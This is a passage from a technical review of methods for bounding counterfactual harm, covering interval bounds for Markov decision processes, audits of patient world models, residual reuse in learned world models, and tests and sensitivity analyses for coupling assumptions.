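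| Setting | Worst case, interval method | Worst case, Gumbel-max | Width with both assumptions | Width with neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, p = 0.9 | 346 | 304 | 0.082 | 0.100 |
| Grid, p = 0.4 | −81 | −230 | 0.552 | 0.646 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 | 0.138 | 0.140 |
| Frozen Lake | 37 | 3 | 0.307 | 0.359 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 | 0.180 | 0.190 |

The interval method should do better in this comparison, because it optimises the same worst case that the test measures. The size of the gap still matters, because in the sepsis simulator a policy that looks best under Gumbel-max can do far worse under another mechanism that makes the same predictions. But on some individual paths, including one sepsis history that ended catastrophically, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average across the possible mechanisms.

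Lally and colleagues infer from the small differences in width that their assumptions aren't too restrictive. However, an average over many transitions can hide cases in which the bounds come entirely from the assumptions. For a patient who took treatment 2 and died, the formulas without the assumptions put her chance of having lived untreated anywhere from 0 to 1. With counterfactual stability, the chance is exactly 0, but the true figure in the running example is 0.5. Users can switch the assumptions off, and probably should when bounding harm, unless they have separate grounds for believing them.

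A further test relied on the fact that a new policy's counterfactual rewards, averaged over enough recorded paths, must equal its ordinary expected reward. In the less predictable grid, the averaged bounds contained the true expected reward, and the Gumbel-max estimate came close to it. Every coupling that matches the transition probabilities passes this test, so passing it is no evidence that a coupling is right for any individual path.

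### Adding statistical error

The calculations so far assume known transition probabilities. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti extend the method to probabilities estimated from data. They calculate a confidence interval for every transition, then find the widest counterfactual bounds that any model within those intervals allows. If the intervals contain the true process with 90% confidence, the counterfactual bounds contain the true counterfactual process with at least 90% confidence.

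That guarantee covers sampling error. It relies on counterfactual stability, counterfactual monotonicity, no hidden confounding, and advance knowledge of which transitions are possible. The 90% doesn't account for uncertainty about these assumptions.

One experiment separates the two kinds of uncertainty. In the more predictable grid, the true expected reward of one policy is 333. The researchers calculated bounds on what the policy would have achieved on each of 100 recorded paths, then averaged those bounds.

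| Paths used to learn the model | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Model known exactly | 249 | 387 |

A hundred times more data reduces the width of the range from 215 to 148. Perfect knowledge of the model would reduce it only to 138, and that remaining width comes from not knowing the coupling.

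After an accident, the extension can also be used to find the smallest number of recorded actions that would have had to be different for the expected result to reach a given standard, whatever the mechanism. In one grid example, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but none would have reached the goal. With two actions changed, more than 60% of paths would have reached it. Under the Gumbel-max model, fewer changes often appeared to be enough than the bounds could guarantee. An investigator who relied on that model might blame one decision when correcting it alone might not have been enough.

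### An audit of patient world models

Intermediate states can tighten the bounds on harm, as in the earlier example of a drug that acts through inflammation. In *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, Qi and Xiong (2026) study patient world models, which simulate how patients respond to treatment over time and can stand in for parts of a clinical trial. In their basic set-up, a patient receives treatment A or B, which leads to one of several health states. Everyone then gets the same follow-up care, and the final outcome is good or bad. A patient is harmed if they have a bad outcome with A but would have had a good one with B.

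Their central example has three health states. Each is equally likely after either treatment, and in each of them the risk of a bad outcome is 1/2. Two mechanisms fit these numbers:

- Half of patients would have a bad outcome in every state, and half in none. The choice of treatment makes no difference to anyone, so H = 0.
- The treatment always changes the patient's state. Those who would be in states 1, 2 and 3 with A would be in states 2, 3 and 1 with B. Each patient would have a bad outcome in either one or two of the three states, and all six such patterns are equally common. For any two states, a third of patients would do badly in one and well in the other, so H = 1/3.

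The mechanisms agree on the chance of every state, the risk in every state and every combination of state and outcome after each treatment.

H cannot exceed 1/3 here, although the overall risks of 1/2 and 1/2 would allow it to be as high as 1/2. The limit is lower because each patient has a single response rule, which specifies how she would fare in each state with the follow-up care and applies to both of her imagined histories. For H to reach 1/2 when the treatment always changes the state as above, every patient would need opposite outcomes in states 1 and 2, in states 2 and 3, and in states 3 and 1. But there are only two possible outcomes, so at least two of the three states must have the same one.

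A method that bounds each pair of states separately misses this. It can assume that a patient would do well in state 2 when comparing it with state 1, but badly in state 2 when comparing it with state 3. No actual patient could behave that way, though the result is still a valid upper limit. Qi and Xiong give formulas for the exact limits for up to three states, at any combination of risks.

Discarding an intermediate step can also lose information. In an example with another stage between the health state and the final outcome, the known transition probabilities limit H to 0.32. If an analyst keeps only the final risk for each health state, the limit rises to 0.5.

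### How far the assumptions can bend

The limit of 1/3 requires two assumptions. First, the hidden causes of the health state must be independent of the hidden causes of the final outcome. Frailty could violate this by affecting both the health state and the outcome. Second, the initial treatment must influence the final outcome only through the health state. A drug that slowly damages the kidneys could violate this if the recorded state doesn't include kidney function.

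Qi and Xiong allow for limited violations with two budgets. The dependence budget, ρ, is the largest amount by which the probability of any combination of states and response rules may differ from what independence implies. The mismatch budget, δ, is the largest share of patients whose outcome in a given state may depend on which treatment they had first. In the three-state example, the possible values of H are then exactly those from

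0 to min{1/2, 1/3 + (ρ + δ)/2}.

The division by two comes from the equal overall risks, which mean that the treatment saves as many patients as it harms. H is therefore half the share of patients whose outcome changes, and each budget can increase that share by at most its own size. With ρ = δ = 0.05, the upper limit rises from 0.333 to 0.383. Once the budgets add up to 1/3, the limit returns to 1/2 and the information about health states no longer helps.

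The lower limit is 0 for any budgets, so the audit can't show that anyone is harmed in this example. The right values for ρ and δ generally can't be determined from the data either. The formula is exact only for this symmetrical example, and for other cases Qi and Xiong give valid limits that may be too wide. AI tools assisted with the proofs and code in their workshop paper, and they say it still needs independent review, though the three-state example is simple enough to check by hand.

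Using the health states also adds estimation error, since researchers have to estimate more probabilities. Qi and Xiong compared their limits with limits based only on final outcomes, using the same total number of observations for both. With 500 observations, ignoring the health states gave narrower ranges in all six settings they tried, but with 50,000, using the states was better in five of the six.

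Qi and Xiong then applied the audit to two public simulators. One of them, EpiCare, is a benchmark for learning treatment policies, and its simulated patients can have lasting individual traits that might link one stage to the next. Across 120 configurations with about a million simulated patients each, they found almost no such link. The largest estimate of dependence was below 0.0002, and in every case the data were compatible with none. To measure dependence, they had to specify how random numbers carry over between the two treatments, because EpiCare's transition probabilities don't determine this. The result therefore describes EpiCare under one choice of coupling, and is not evidence that real patients' frailty has so little effect.

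In a separate experiment on EpiCare, requiring a single response rule didn't tighten the limits in any of the 240 cases that kept the original transition probabilities. It tightened them only when Qi and Xiong altered those probabilities, and then by at most 0.11.

The requirement can't help at all in the other simulator, the sepsis model from Oberst and Sontag's study. That simulator records the patient's current treatments as part of her state, so two patients who started on different treatments are never in the same intermediate state unless they have already died or gone home. A single response rule can then consistently pair the states after one treatment with those after the other in the most harmful way. Adding treatment history to a simulator's states may well improve its predictions, but here it also removed the overlap that could have ruled out some of the more harmful couplings.

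## When can a learned world model recover what another action would have done?

Unlike a hand-built simulator, whose rules somebody wrote, a learned world model has to learn its rules from recorded outcomes. Many such models are generators, which draw random noise and turn it into an outcome. One could therefore try to answer a counterfactual question by inferring the noise behind the recorded outcome, then running the model with the same noise and the default action.

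Write T_a(u) for the outcome that the model generates from noise u under action a. If the model is invertible, the earlier formula for invertible mechanisms gives its answer:

y_ā = T_ā(T_a⁻¹(y)).

This assumes that a noise value means the same thing under both actions, and training gives no reason to believe that.

### Relabelling the noise

Suppose the severity of an illness averages 5 points with the action and 6 with the default. In both cases it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A generator could learn

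Y_a = 5 + u and Y_ā = 6 + u,

where u is standard normal. A patient with a severity of 7 under the action has u = 2, so she would have had a severity of 8 under the default. The action helped her by 1 point.

Reflecting the noise under the default only gives Y_ā = 6 − u. The standard normal distribution is symmetric, so the predictions for both actions stay the same. But the same patient would now have had a severity of 4 under the default, so the action harmed her by 3 points. Across all patients, the expected harm is 0 with the original generator and about 0.4 points with the reflected one, under which the action makes 31% of patients worse off.

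*Counterfactual World Models* proves the general version. For each action a, let G_a be any invertible relabelling of the noise that leaves the noise distribution unchanged. Replacing T_a(u) with T_a(G_a(u)) changes no prediction, but the counterfactual answer becomes

y_ā = T_ā(G_ā(G_a⁻¹(T_a⁻¹(y)))).

The relabellings cancel if they are the same for both actions. Otherwise they can change the answer, as the reflection did. Conversely, the theorem shows that any other invertible generator with the same noise distribution and predictions is a relabelling of this kind.

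When the noise is a single normally distributed number, the only continuous relabelling is reflection. With two independent normal numbers, one can rotate the pair by any angle, so infinitely many smooth generators give identical predictions but different counterfactuals.

### Knowledge that fixes the labels

Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, prove that two invertible mechanisms give the same counterfactuals exactly when a single relabelling of the noise, shared by all actions, turns one into the other. Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models*, include the same condition in their definition of identifiability for learned models of this type. Under this definition, every model that fits the data must recover the same noise, up to a relabelling that doesn't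 depend on the action.

Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah give three sets of assumptions that guarantee this:

- **No confounding.** The noise is independent of the action, and the outcome is a single number that rises with the noise under every action.
- **An instrument.** Hidden factors may influence both the action and the outcome, but something unrelated to the noise, such as a random assignment, also shifts the choice of action. It must shift that choice strongly and take at least as many values as there are actions. The outcome must again rise with the noise under every action.
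- **A recorded trait.** Once one knows the trait, the noise is independent of the action. The trait must also change the distribution of the noise enough. The outcome can have several dimensions and need not rise with the noise.

Without confounding, the counterfactual outcome follows from rank preservation, the assumption that a case keeps its rank among outcomes when the action changes. Requiring the outcome to rise with u builds in this assumption. In the example, it selects 6 + u over 6 − u and therefore gives the lower figure for harm.

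The recorded trait, by contrast, lets data rule out some relabellings. Suppose that noise averages 1 instead of 0 among patients at a second hospital, perhaps because they are frailer. The original generator predicts average severities there of 6 with the action and 7 with the default. The reflected one predicts 6 and 5, so we can tell from the second hospital's records which is wrong. The only relabelling that preserves both hospitals' distributions is the one that leaves the noise unchanged.

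This reasoning assumes that the hospitals differ only in how common each noise value is. If the treatment worked differently at the second hospital, we could learn nothing about the labels from the comparison. The theorem also requires the mechanism to vary smoothly with the action, as it might when the action is a dose, although the example needs only two actions.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested the method with a recorded trait by giving a model one point on a hidden ellipse and having it draw the rest. Its average error was 1%, compared with about 6,600% for generators that ignored the causal structure.

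They also simulated video streaming, where the hidden quantity is the capacity of the network link. They asked what download speed another video quality would have achieved on the same link. Assuming that the outcome (download speed) rises with the noise (link capacity) makes physical sense, because more capacity means faster downloads at any quality. When qualities were chosen at random, the method's squared error was 4% of that of a standard simulator, which assumes that quality doesn't affect speed. With only an instrument or only a recorded trait, it was about 10%.

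Neural causal models, which use neural networks as the functions of a structural causal model, take different inputs. As Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues describe it, the version by Kevin Xia, Yushu Pan and Elias Bareinboim is fitted using a causal diagram and both observational and interventional data, for variables with finitely many values, and is then used to identify and estimate counterfactuals. A diagram shows which variables affect which, but not how. The three populations with 0%, 10% and 20% of patients harmed all have the same diagram and the same death rates, so no method with only these inputs can determine H for them.

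### Reusing the forecast's error

The positive result in *Counterfactual World Models* avoids inferring the noise at all. Let μ_a be the model's average prediction for action a, given the starting state. After observing an outcome y, estimate the outcome under the default as

ŷ_ā = y + μ_ā − μ_a.

The forecast error y − μ_a is called the residual, and the rule adds this residual to the forecast for the other action.

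The rule is exact when the effects of the action and the disturbance add, so that Y_a = m(a) + q(ε), where q can be any function. The average prediction is then m(a) plus the average of q(ε), so the residual is q(ε) minus its average, which doesn't depend on the action. Adding this residual to the forecast for the default gives m(ā) + q(ε), which is the true counterfactual. Even if several disturbances would have produced the same outcome, they all give the same counterfactual, so it isn't necessary to identify which one occurred. The paper proves that no other rule is exact in every additive world.

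The rule assumes that switching actions changes the outcome by the same amount in every case. When the effects don't add, its mean squared error equals the variance of Y_ā − Y_a, the individual effect of switching.

Physics can keep that variance small. If a boat's motor and a current push it as separate forces, the current can alter the motor's effect only by first moving the boat somewhere the forces are different. This takes time. Over a step of length h, the change in the boat's position is

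h · v(a) + h · w(ε) + a remainder,

where v and w are the separate contributions of the motor and the current. If the root-mean-square size of the remainder is at most C·h², the rule's root-mean-square error is at most

2C·h².

The disturbance itself moves the outcome by an amount proportional to h. Under a mild condition, the share of the disturbance's variance that the rule leaves unexplained therefore shrinks in proportion to h². The paper also proves that no method using the same information can guarantee a smaller worst-case error to leading order, even given the exact distribution of outcomes under every action.

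The forecasts must also describe what the actions cause. An autopilot that steers from the same images the model receives, with some random variation, produces suitable records. Records from a skipper who feels the current and steers against it are unsuitable, because her steering depends on information about the current that the model lacks.

### One boat, two currents

Suppose a model boat can head east or west at 1 metre per second for one second. Heading east is the action, and heading west is the default. A hidden current is equally likely to flow east or west. Its speed is 0.5 metres per second at the starting point, increasing by 0.05 metres per second for each metre east of there and decreasing by the same amount for each metre west.

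| | Current flows east | Current flows west | Average forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boat heads east | 1.54 m | 0.49 m | 1.01 m |
| Boat heads west | −0.51 m | −1.46 m | −0.99 m |

The boat heads east and ends up at 1.54 metres, which is 0.53 metres further than the average forecast. Adding this residual to the forecast for heading west gives −0.46 metres. The true position is −0.51 metres, so the estimate is off by 5 centimetres, within the theorem's bound of about 5.7 centimetres. The forecast alone would have been off by 48 centimetres.

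Halving the step to half a second reduces the error to a quarter of its previous size, about 1.3 centimetres. The share of the disturbance's variance that the rule leaves unexplained falls from 1.1% to 0.3%.

### Tests on simulated machines

The paper tests the rule mainly on five simulators: a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm, a machine that carries a glass of liquid, and an underwater vehicle. Each step includes a hidden disturbance, such as an offset in a motor's target. The model receives only images, which pretrained encoders convert into lists of numbers. The researchers left these encoders unchanged and trained a predictor on about 8,000 ordinary episodes per simulator, none of which showed two actions under the same disturbance.

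They scored the results by R², the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explain. Perfect predictions score 100%, and always guessing the average scores 0%.

On the first four simulators, the ordinary forecasts scored 38–46%. Adding the residual raised the scores to 86–96% without retraining the networks. A predictor given the simulator and its full state, but not the disturbance that had occurred, scored only about 50%. The researchers had set the disturbances to account for roughly half of the variation, so that figure is not an estimate of how unpredictable real machines are.

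Two checks suggest that the gain comes from the recorded event. Copying the observed outcome scored 7–43%, and using the outcome of a different event from the same starting state scored between −15% and 6%.

The best scores came from adding the residual after converting the encoder's output into physical quantities such as joint angles, a step that requires labelled examples. Adding the residual directly to the encoder's output scored 73–94%. The underwater vehicle scored only 71–74% even with the conversion, and needed sixteen times more data to reach 90–94%. Four other encoders scored 81–95% on the first four simulators, except for one pairing that failed a preliminary check.

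A second set of tests covered hindsight planning, or finding a command that would have reached a goal in the event that just occurred. Each test replayed the event with the chosen command and the same disturbance. Residual reuse found a successful command in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for the ordinary forecasts. A planner given the true simulator but not the outcome succeeded in 14–23% of events, and one given both the simulator and the disturbance succeeded in all of them.

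The advantage of reusing residuals didn't reliably carry over to later events. Reuse improved later decisions when one fault lasted for the whole episode. When each step had a new disturbance, it changed success by between −4 and 6 percentage points, and with no disturbances it made later decisions worse. Assessing harm after the fact involves predicting what another action would have done in the same event, which is where reuse worked.

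### Where the rule fails

The paper measures failure by an interaction ratio, which is the rule's squared error divided by the squared error of the best forecast that doesn't use the observed outcome. Both errors are calculated with exact average predictions. A ratio of 0 means the rule is exact, and a ratio above 1 means it is less accurate than that forecast.

| Disturbance and measured outcome | Interaction ratio |
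| --- | --- |
| Outside load on the robot hand, wrist angles | 0.001 |
| Motor offset in the robot hand, wrist angles | 0.03 |
| Motor offset in the robot hand, fingertip positions | 0.03–0.12 |
| Uncertain friction in the joints, joint or cup position | 0.74–1.08 |
| Offset that may make a pusher touch a block, block velocity | 1.5–1.9 |
| Thrust offset in the underwater vehicle, cosine of its pitch | 1.7 |
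| Hand motor that scales the command, wrist angles | 2.0 |
| Uniform current on a boat, raw pixels | 2.1 |

When an action works through contact, a small disturbance can switch its effect on or off, because a slightly different push may miss the block altogether. On the block's velocities, forecasts that ignored the outcome scored 20–39%. The rule scored between −44% and 6% even with exact average predictions, so better learning can't fix this.

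**Disturbances that scale the command.** Suppose a worn motor delivers either all or half of the commanded movement, with equal probability. After a command to go 1 metre forward, the machine moves 0.5 metres, which is 0.25 less than the average forecast. For a command to go 1 metre back, the rule adds the same −0.25 to the forecast of −0.75 and gets −1. The true answer is −0.5, so the rule has doubled the forecast's error, and it would do the same for a shorter step. With a fault of this type in the trained robot hand, the corrected forecasts scored about −12%, compared with 41–42% for the ordinary forecasts.

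The cosine of the vehicle's pitch is the same whether its nose points 10 degrees up or 10 degrees down. A push that raises the nose lowers the cosine in the first case and raises it in the second, so the residual can have the wrong sign under another action. The sine rises steadily with pitch near level, so it doesn't have this problem, and its ratio is 0. Pixels fail for a related reason. A current shifts the boat's edges in the image, and adding that pixel change to an image of the boat elsewhere produces a smudge instead of a moved boat.

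How short a step must be depends on the machine, because the theorem gives only the rate at which the error shrinks. Uncertain friction acts through its own channel, but it changed the outcomes so little that the interaction was about as large as the disturbance's whole effect. In a separate test with a boat, the ratio of the interaction to the whole effect stayed near 0.02 however fast the current changed over time, but rose to 0.49 when the current's eddies were barely larger than the boat. The ratio depends on how much the current differs between the places the two actions lead to.

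All of these ratios come from simulators that can replay an event with another action. With ordinary records, we can detect some large interactions but can't confirm that an interaction is small.

### What this allows for harm

If harm is simply a difference in outcome, such as extra metres of drift, the observed outcome cancels:

y − ŷ_ā = μ_a − μ_ā.

The rule then assigns the average effect to every event. The resulting expected harm is the lowest that the average effect allows, and ordinary forecasts would give the same figure. For outcomes measured by a single number, however, the error bound implies that the true expected harm exceeds this figure by at most 2C·h².

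The observed outcome becomes useful when harm depends on crossing a threshold. Suppose the model boat has to stay within 0.75 metres of its starting point because there are swimmers on both sides. It heads east and ends up among them, at 1.54 metres. Before the event, even a perfect forecaster could only have given heading west a 50% chance of keeping the boat within that limit. The corrected estimate for heading west is −0.46 metres, which correctly puts the boat within the limit, so heading east did harm. If the current had flowed west, heading east would have been safe and heading west would not. H is therefore 0.5, whereas the two risks alone, each 0.5, would only place it between 0 and 0.5.

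The method may work for physical near-misses of this type. An investigator could ask whether a drone caught by a gust would have missed a bystander under another command. A 5-centimetre error wouldn't matter if the estimated clearance were 2 metres. If the drone hit something, the contact has already altered the recorded outcome, so the analysis has to use the last step before the impact. The method also covers only one step at a time, so it can assess a last-moment command but not a default that would have unfolded over a minute of flying.

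Medicine has no comparable general argument. An allergy to treatment 2 affects only patients who take the drug, so it acts through the treatment, much as wear acts through a motor's command. Doctors also often measure outcomes weeks or months later, as with the stroke trial's 90-day scores, which gives treatment and illness time to interact. Minute-by-minute changes in a measure such as blood pressure might be closer to the physical case, but someone would have to show that the drug and the hidden disturbance act separately. The effect of a housing voucher on a family's mental health is even less like the physical case, since no law of motion describes how the family's hidden circumstances combine with the offer.

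## Can any data or experiment check the assumptions?

Data can refute some assumptions about how outcomes pair up, but agreement with the data doesn't confirm them. An assumption is refutable if it rules out results that a study could produce. If those results don't appear, the assumption remains possible, but so does every other pairing that allows the observed results.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes handling the two kinds of assumption separately. The analyst first models the interventional distributions, which experiments can usually test, and then picks a coupling, a choice the paper calls "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". That is true of the paper's models because they are Markovian, meaning they have no hidden confounding. But when hidden traits influence people's choices, data can rule out some couplings.

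### A test that monotonicity can fail

Suppose someone claims that a drug never makes anyone worse off. Whatever a patient chooses when left free, her outcome is then at least as bad as it would be with the drug and no worse than it would be without it. Averaging over all patients limits P(Y = 1), the share who die when people choose for themselves:

r_a ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ r_ā.

Tian and Pearl derived the same test, with r_a and r_ā exchanged, for the opposite claim that the action never saves anyone. The test needs data from both a trial and a survey, and these data must also pass the earlier consistency check, which applies with or without monotonicity.

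Suppose a trial gives the usual risks of death, 20% with the drug and 50% without it. In a survey, half of patients take the drug, and 4% of those who take it die, compared with 8% of those who avoid it, so 6% die overall. These data pass the consistency check, but they also show that the drug would harm some patients, because the overall death rate is below the 20% expected if everyone took it. Since only 4% of the takers die, the avoiders would need a 36% risk with the drug to bring the average to 20%. Only 8% of them die without it, so the drug would kill at least 28% of avoiders who would otherwise live, or at least 14% of all patients. The data therefore also refute independence, which would make H equal to 0.1, below this minimum of 0.14.

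A violation could also mean that the trial and the survey drew on different populations. Tian and Pearl point out that someone who is certain of monotonicity can use the inequalities to check for this. A violation shows only that monotonicity and the match between the populations can't both be true.

Treatment 2 kills 10% of patients who would have lived untreated, so the claim that it harms nobody is false. But if a random half of patients receive it, the claim still passes every test. Overall, 35% of patients die, which is between 20% and 50%, and the data also pass the consistency check.

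No other test of the same data would help, because Tian and Pearl show that any results satisfying the inequalities could have come from a population in which monotonicity is true. The data violate the inequalities exactly when their lower bound on H is above zero. If an automated system assigns treatment using only recorded inputs, then among patients with the same inputs, P(Y = 1) is a weighted average of r_a and r_ā. In that case the test only checks whether the drug lowers the average risk, which treatment 2 does.

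*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) expresses the difference in terms of cost. Its method chooses among candidate experiments, each with an assigned cost. In an example about physical activity and diabetes, researchers could run four of the five candidates. The fifth is the probability that physical activity causes diabetes in someone who would otherwise not have had it. No trial can measure this probability, so setting it to zero is an assumption, known as monotonicity, and the listed cost of 1 is for making that assumption.

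### Unequal spread in physical outcomes

For physical systems, the assumption to check is that the effects of the action and the hidden disturbance add. If they do, changing the action shifts every outcome by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. A difference in spread between actions therefore shows that the action's effect depends on the disturbance.

*Counterfactual World Models* gives a lower limit on the error of residual reuse, the rule that adds the observed forecast error to the forecast for another action. The rule's root-mean-square error is at least the difference between the standard deviations of the outcome under the two actions.

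The worn motor from the earlier example delivers either half or all of the commanded movement, with equal probability. A command to go 1 metre moves the machine 0.5 or 1 metre, with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. A command to go 3 metres moves it 1.5 or 3 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.75 metres. The rule's error must be at least the difference between these standard deviations, 0.5 metres, and here it is exactly that. An engineer can discover that the spread changes with the command from ordinary records, by training a second model to predict the squared forecast error for each command.

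But for 1 metre forward and 1 metre back, the standard deviation is 0.25 in both cases, so the lower limit is zero, even though the rule's actual error is still 0.5 metres. Comparing the full shapes of the two distributions is sometimes more sensitive than comparing their standard deviations, but here the shapes are identical too. Equal spreads can occur with no interaction or with a very large one.

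Unequal spreads are a warning sign only if the disturbance has the same distribution under both actions. If a skipper heads east only in calm water, the results of heading east will be less scattered, even if the current and the motor act separately.

In a drug trial, if severity varies more in one arm than in the other, the drug can't change everyone's severity by the same amount. This difference doesn't refute rank preservation, which is compatible with any pair of distributions.

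### What an experiment can sample

These tests use indirect evidence, because a direct check would require recording both outcomes for the same person and counting the cases of harm. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) characterises the counterfactual probabilities that researchers can infer from experiments. H is not one of them without an added assumption such as monotonicity.

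In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) ask which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can sample directly. They call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions on one unit, such as a patient, yields a sample from it. Counterfactual randomisation makes it possible to realize some distributions that researchers had considered out of reach.

In the first, the experimenter records what a person would naturally choose and then assigns the actual action at random. With two actions, this gives the same risks for choosers and avoiders as the earlier calculations, which subtracted survey results from trial results. But it takes one study instead of two, so there is no need to match the populations of separate studies. With three or more actions, subtraction can't separate the groups, so the direct measurement adds new information.

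In the second, the experimenter changes what one part of a system perceives and leaves the rest alone. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a college that uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another for scholarships. If only the name on an application reveals the applicant's race, the college can send the same application to the two models under different names. It then sees the admission decision for a candidate perceived as one race and the scholarship decision for the same candidate perceived as another. In simulations, nearly half of the systems trained with ordinary experimental measures of fairness still discriminated by more than the 5% threshold, while those trained on the direct measure nearly always stayed within it.

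The college can do this because the two decisions come from two models, each of which runs once. Measuring harm would require one mechanism to run twice, because Y_a and Y_ā are the same outcome under different actions. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a unit can undergo each mechanism at most once. They prove that, even with every possible form of counterfactual randomisation, a distribution is realizable only if it doesn't require any variable, including those that lead up to the outcome, under two different conditions. The pair (Y_a, Y_ā) fails this criterion in every causal diagram where the action can affect the outcome. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency fail it too.

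Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that researchers can't calculate H by sampling the distributions that are realizable. They show that no causal diagram makes a non-realizable quantity identifiable from realizable data. They assume that every outcome has some chance of occurring, which excludes the special cases where a risk of 0 or 1 determines H, and they assume nothing about the form of the mechanisms.

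The new data can still guide decisions. In a simulated addiction programme in the same paper, the average benefit of counselling could be anywhere from −1.3 to 1.6 on the study's scale. When people were grouped by the choice they would have made, the range was 5.7 to 11.6 for those who would have gone without counselling and −2.5 to −0.1 for those who would have had it. Counselling only the first group is therefore better than counselling everyone or no one, although the probability of harm remains unknown.

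The same diagram can also represent either a testable assumption or a stronger one that no study can fully check. Yang and Bareinboim describe a diagram in which a diet affects weight and cholesterol separately. As a claim about experiments, the diagram implies that weight and cholesterol are independent among people assigned the same diet, which a trial can test. As a full counterfactual model, it also implies that a person's weights under both diets are jointly independent of her cholesterol levels under both. No experiment can observe all four values for the same person. Yang and Bareinboim recommend avoiding assumptions stronger than the question requires, but a single value for H requires an assumption of this untestable kind.

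### Trying both actions on the same case

The impossibility result depends on the rule that each unit undergoes a mechanism only once. Raghavan and Bareinboim defend the rule with the example of a patient who takes a drug and then an antidote. She may have developed a tolerance in the meantime, so testing her again is in effect testing a new patient. Some designs still run the same case twice and assume that nothing relevant has changed.

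When a disturbance persists, as wear in a motor does, an engineer can test both commands under it. The engineer can command 1 metre forward, bring the machine back to its starting point and command 1 metre back. This gives both outcomes for one state of wear without assuming that the effects of wear and command add. The engineer must instead assume that the wear stays the same between trials. Repeating one command partially checks this, because different results would show that something had changed. Matching results are weaker evidence that nothing changed, since a change might matter only under the other command. The method does not work for a disturbance that never recurs, such as a single gust of wind.

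In a crossover trial, each patient receives both treatments in different periods, in random order. This design replaces an assumption about the coupling with the assumptions that the hidden causes of the patient's outcome are the same in both periods and that the first treatment has no lasting effect.

The first of these is easy to get wrong. Suppose 20% of migraine attacks last all day with a drug and 50% do so without it, and that the length of each attack is random and independent of the others. Each patient treats one attack and leaves another untreated. About 10% of patients (0.2 × 0.5) will have a long treated attack and a short untreated one. But this doesn't show that the drug lengthened any attack, since the two attacks had different causes. The drug could lengthen anywhere from 0 to 20% of attacks.

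If researchers observe many attacks per patient, they can also estimate each patient's own risks with and without the drug, apply the bounds to each patient separately, and average the results, as they would for groups of patients who share a recorded trait. This requires each patient's two risks to be stable, but the causes can vary from attack to attack. A crossover trial can't study death or any other irreversible outcome.

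For artificial agents in simulators, *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) recommends restoring the system to a saved state, making a change and running it again. The analyst must then assume instead that the saved state contains everything that affects the outcome. For software, that includes the random numbers, the clock and any replies from outside services. For a robot, it includes temperature and wear, which moving the joints back to their old angles does not restore.

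The analyst can rerun the original action from the saved state and check whether the recorded outcome recurs. If it doesn't, the saved state is incomplete. Even if it does, the state may omit something that only the alternative action would use, such as a file the original run never opened.

A reset also restores only what was saved. If an AI system gives someone bad medical advice, its developer can restore the system and get different advice, but can't return the patient to their earlier condition. For agents in the real world, *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* instead uses a model built from prior knowledge of similar agents, and warns that counterfactual claims are meaningless without a suitable comparison group.

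### Declaring how strong a hidden dependence might be

Where no test exists, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis, which means stating how strong a hidden dependence might be and reporting how the range for H changes. *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (Peña, 2023) applies this method to records of treatment outcomes when there is no trial and a hidden trait influences both who gets treated and who dies.

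Let m_a and M_a be the lowest and highest risks of death with treatment in any group that shares the hidden trait. The records show how many treated patients died. The risk that untreated patients would have faced with treatment is an average over the hidden groups, so it lies between m_a and M_a. Therefore

P(a, Y = 1) + P(ā) · m_a ≤ r_a ≤ P(a, Y = 1) + P(ā) · M_a.

Exchanging a and ā gives the limits on r_ā. Peña inserts these limits into Tian and Pearl's bounds.

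In his invented example, 24% of patients receive a treatment. Of these, 55% die, compared with 89% of untreated patients. The records alone limit H to between 0 and 0.22. The upper limit can fall if the analyst is willing to declare m_ā, the lowest risk of death without treatment in any hidden group:

| Declared value of m_ā | Upper limit on H |
| --- | --- |
| 0.89 (no hidden differences) | 0.11 |
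| 0.7 (true in the example) | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.45 or less | 0.22 |

Peña reports the figure of 0.18 and says that the analyst needs only a rough idea of the true values. That is reasonable in his example, where everyone knows that the hidden trait is membership of a minority group, which the law forbids recording. Death rates for the two groups might be available from another country or an older study. His claim is much less reasonable when nobody knows what the hidden trait is. The numbers also depend on how finely one divides patients. If the groups were so fine that each patient's outcome was certain, the lowest risk would be 0 and the highest 1, and the method would add no information beyond what is in the records.

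Peña's second method uses a recorded stand-in for the hidden trait, such as whether someone sought help for unrelated illnesses in the past year. The analyst no longer has to declare extreme risks, but the stand-in must be unrelated to the treatment and the outcome among people with the same hidden trait.

These methods address uncertainty about r_a and r_ā, not about the coupling. Even if a perfect trial revealed both risks in Peña's example, H could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.12. To cover the coupling as well, the analyst has to declare something about how the two outcomes go together, as the budgets for patient world models do. One option is their correlation, c. With risks of 0.2 and 0.5,

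H = 0.1 − 0.2c,

where c can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. A treatment with these risks meets a 5% limit on harm only if c is at least 0.25. This tells a reviewer how much positive dependence the safety claim requires. It doesn't say whether the dependence exists, and since each value of c corresponds to one value of H, declaring c without independent grounds amounts to declaring the answer.

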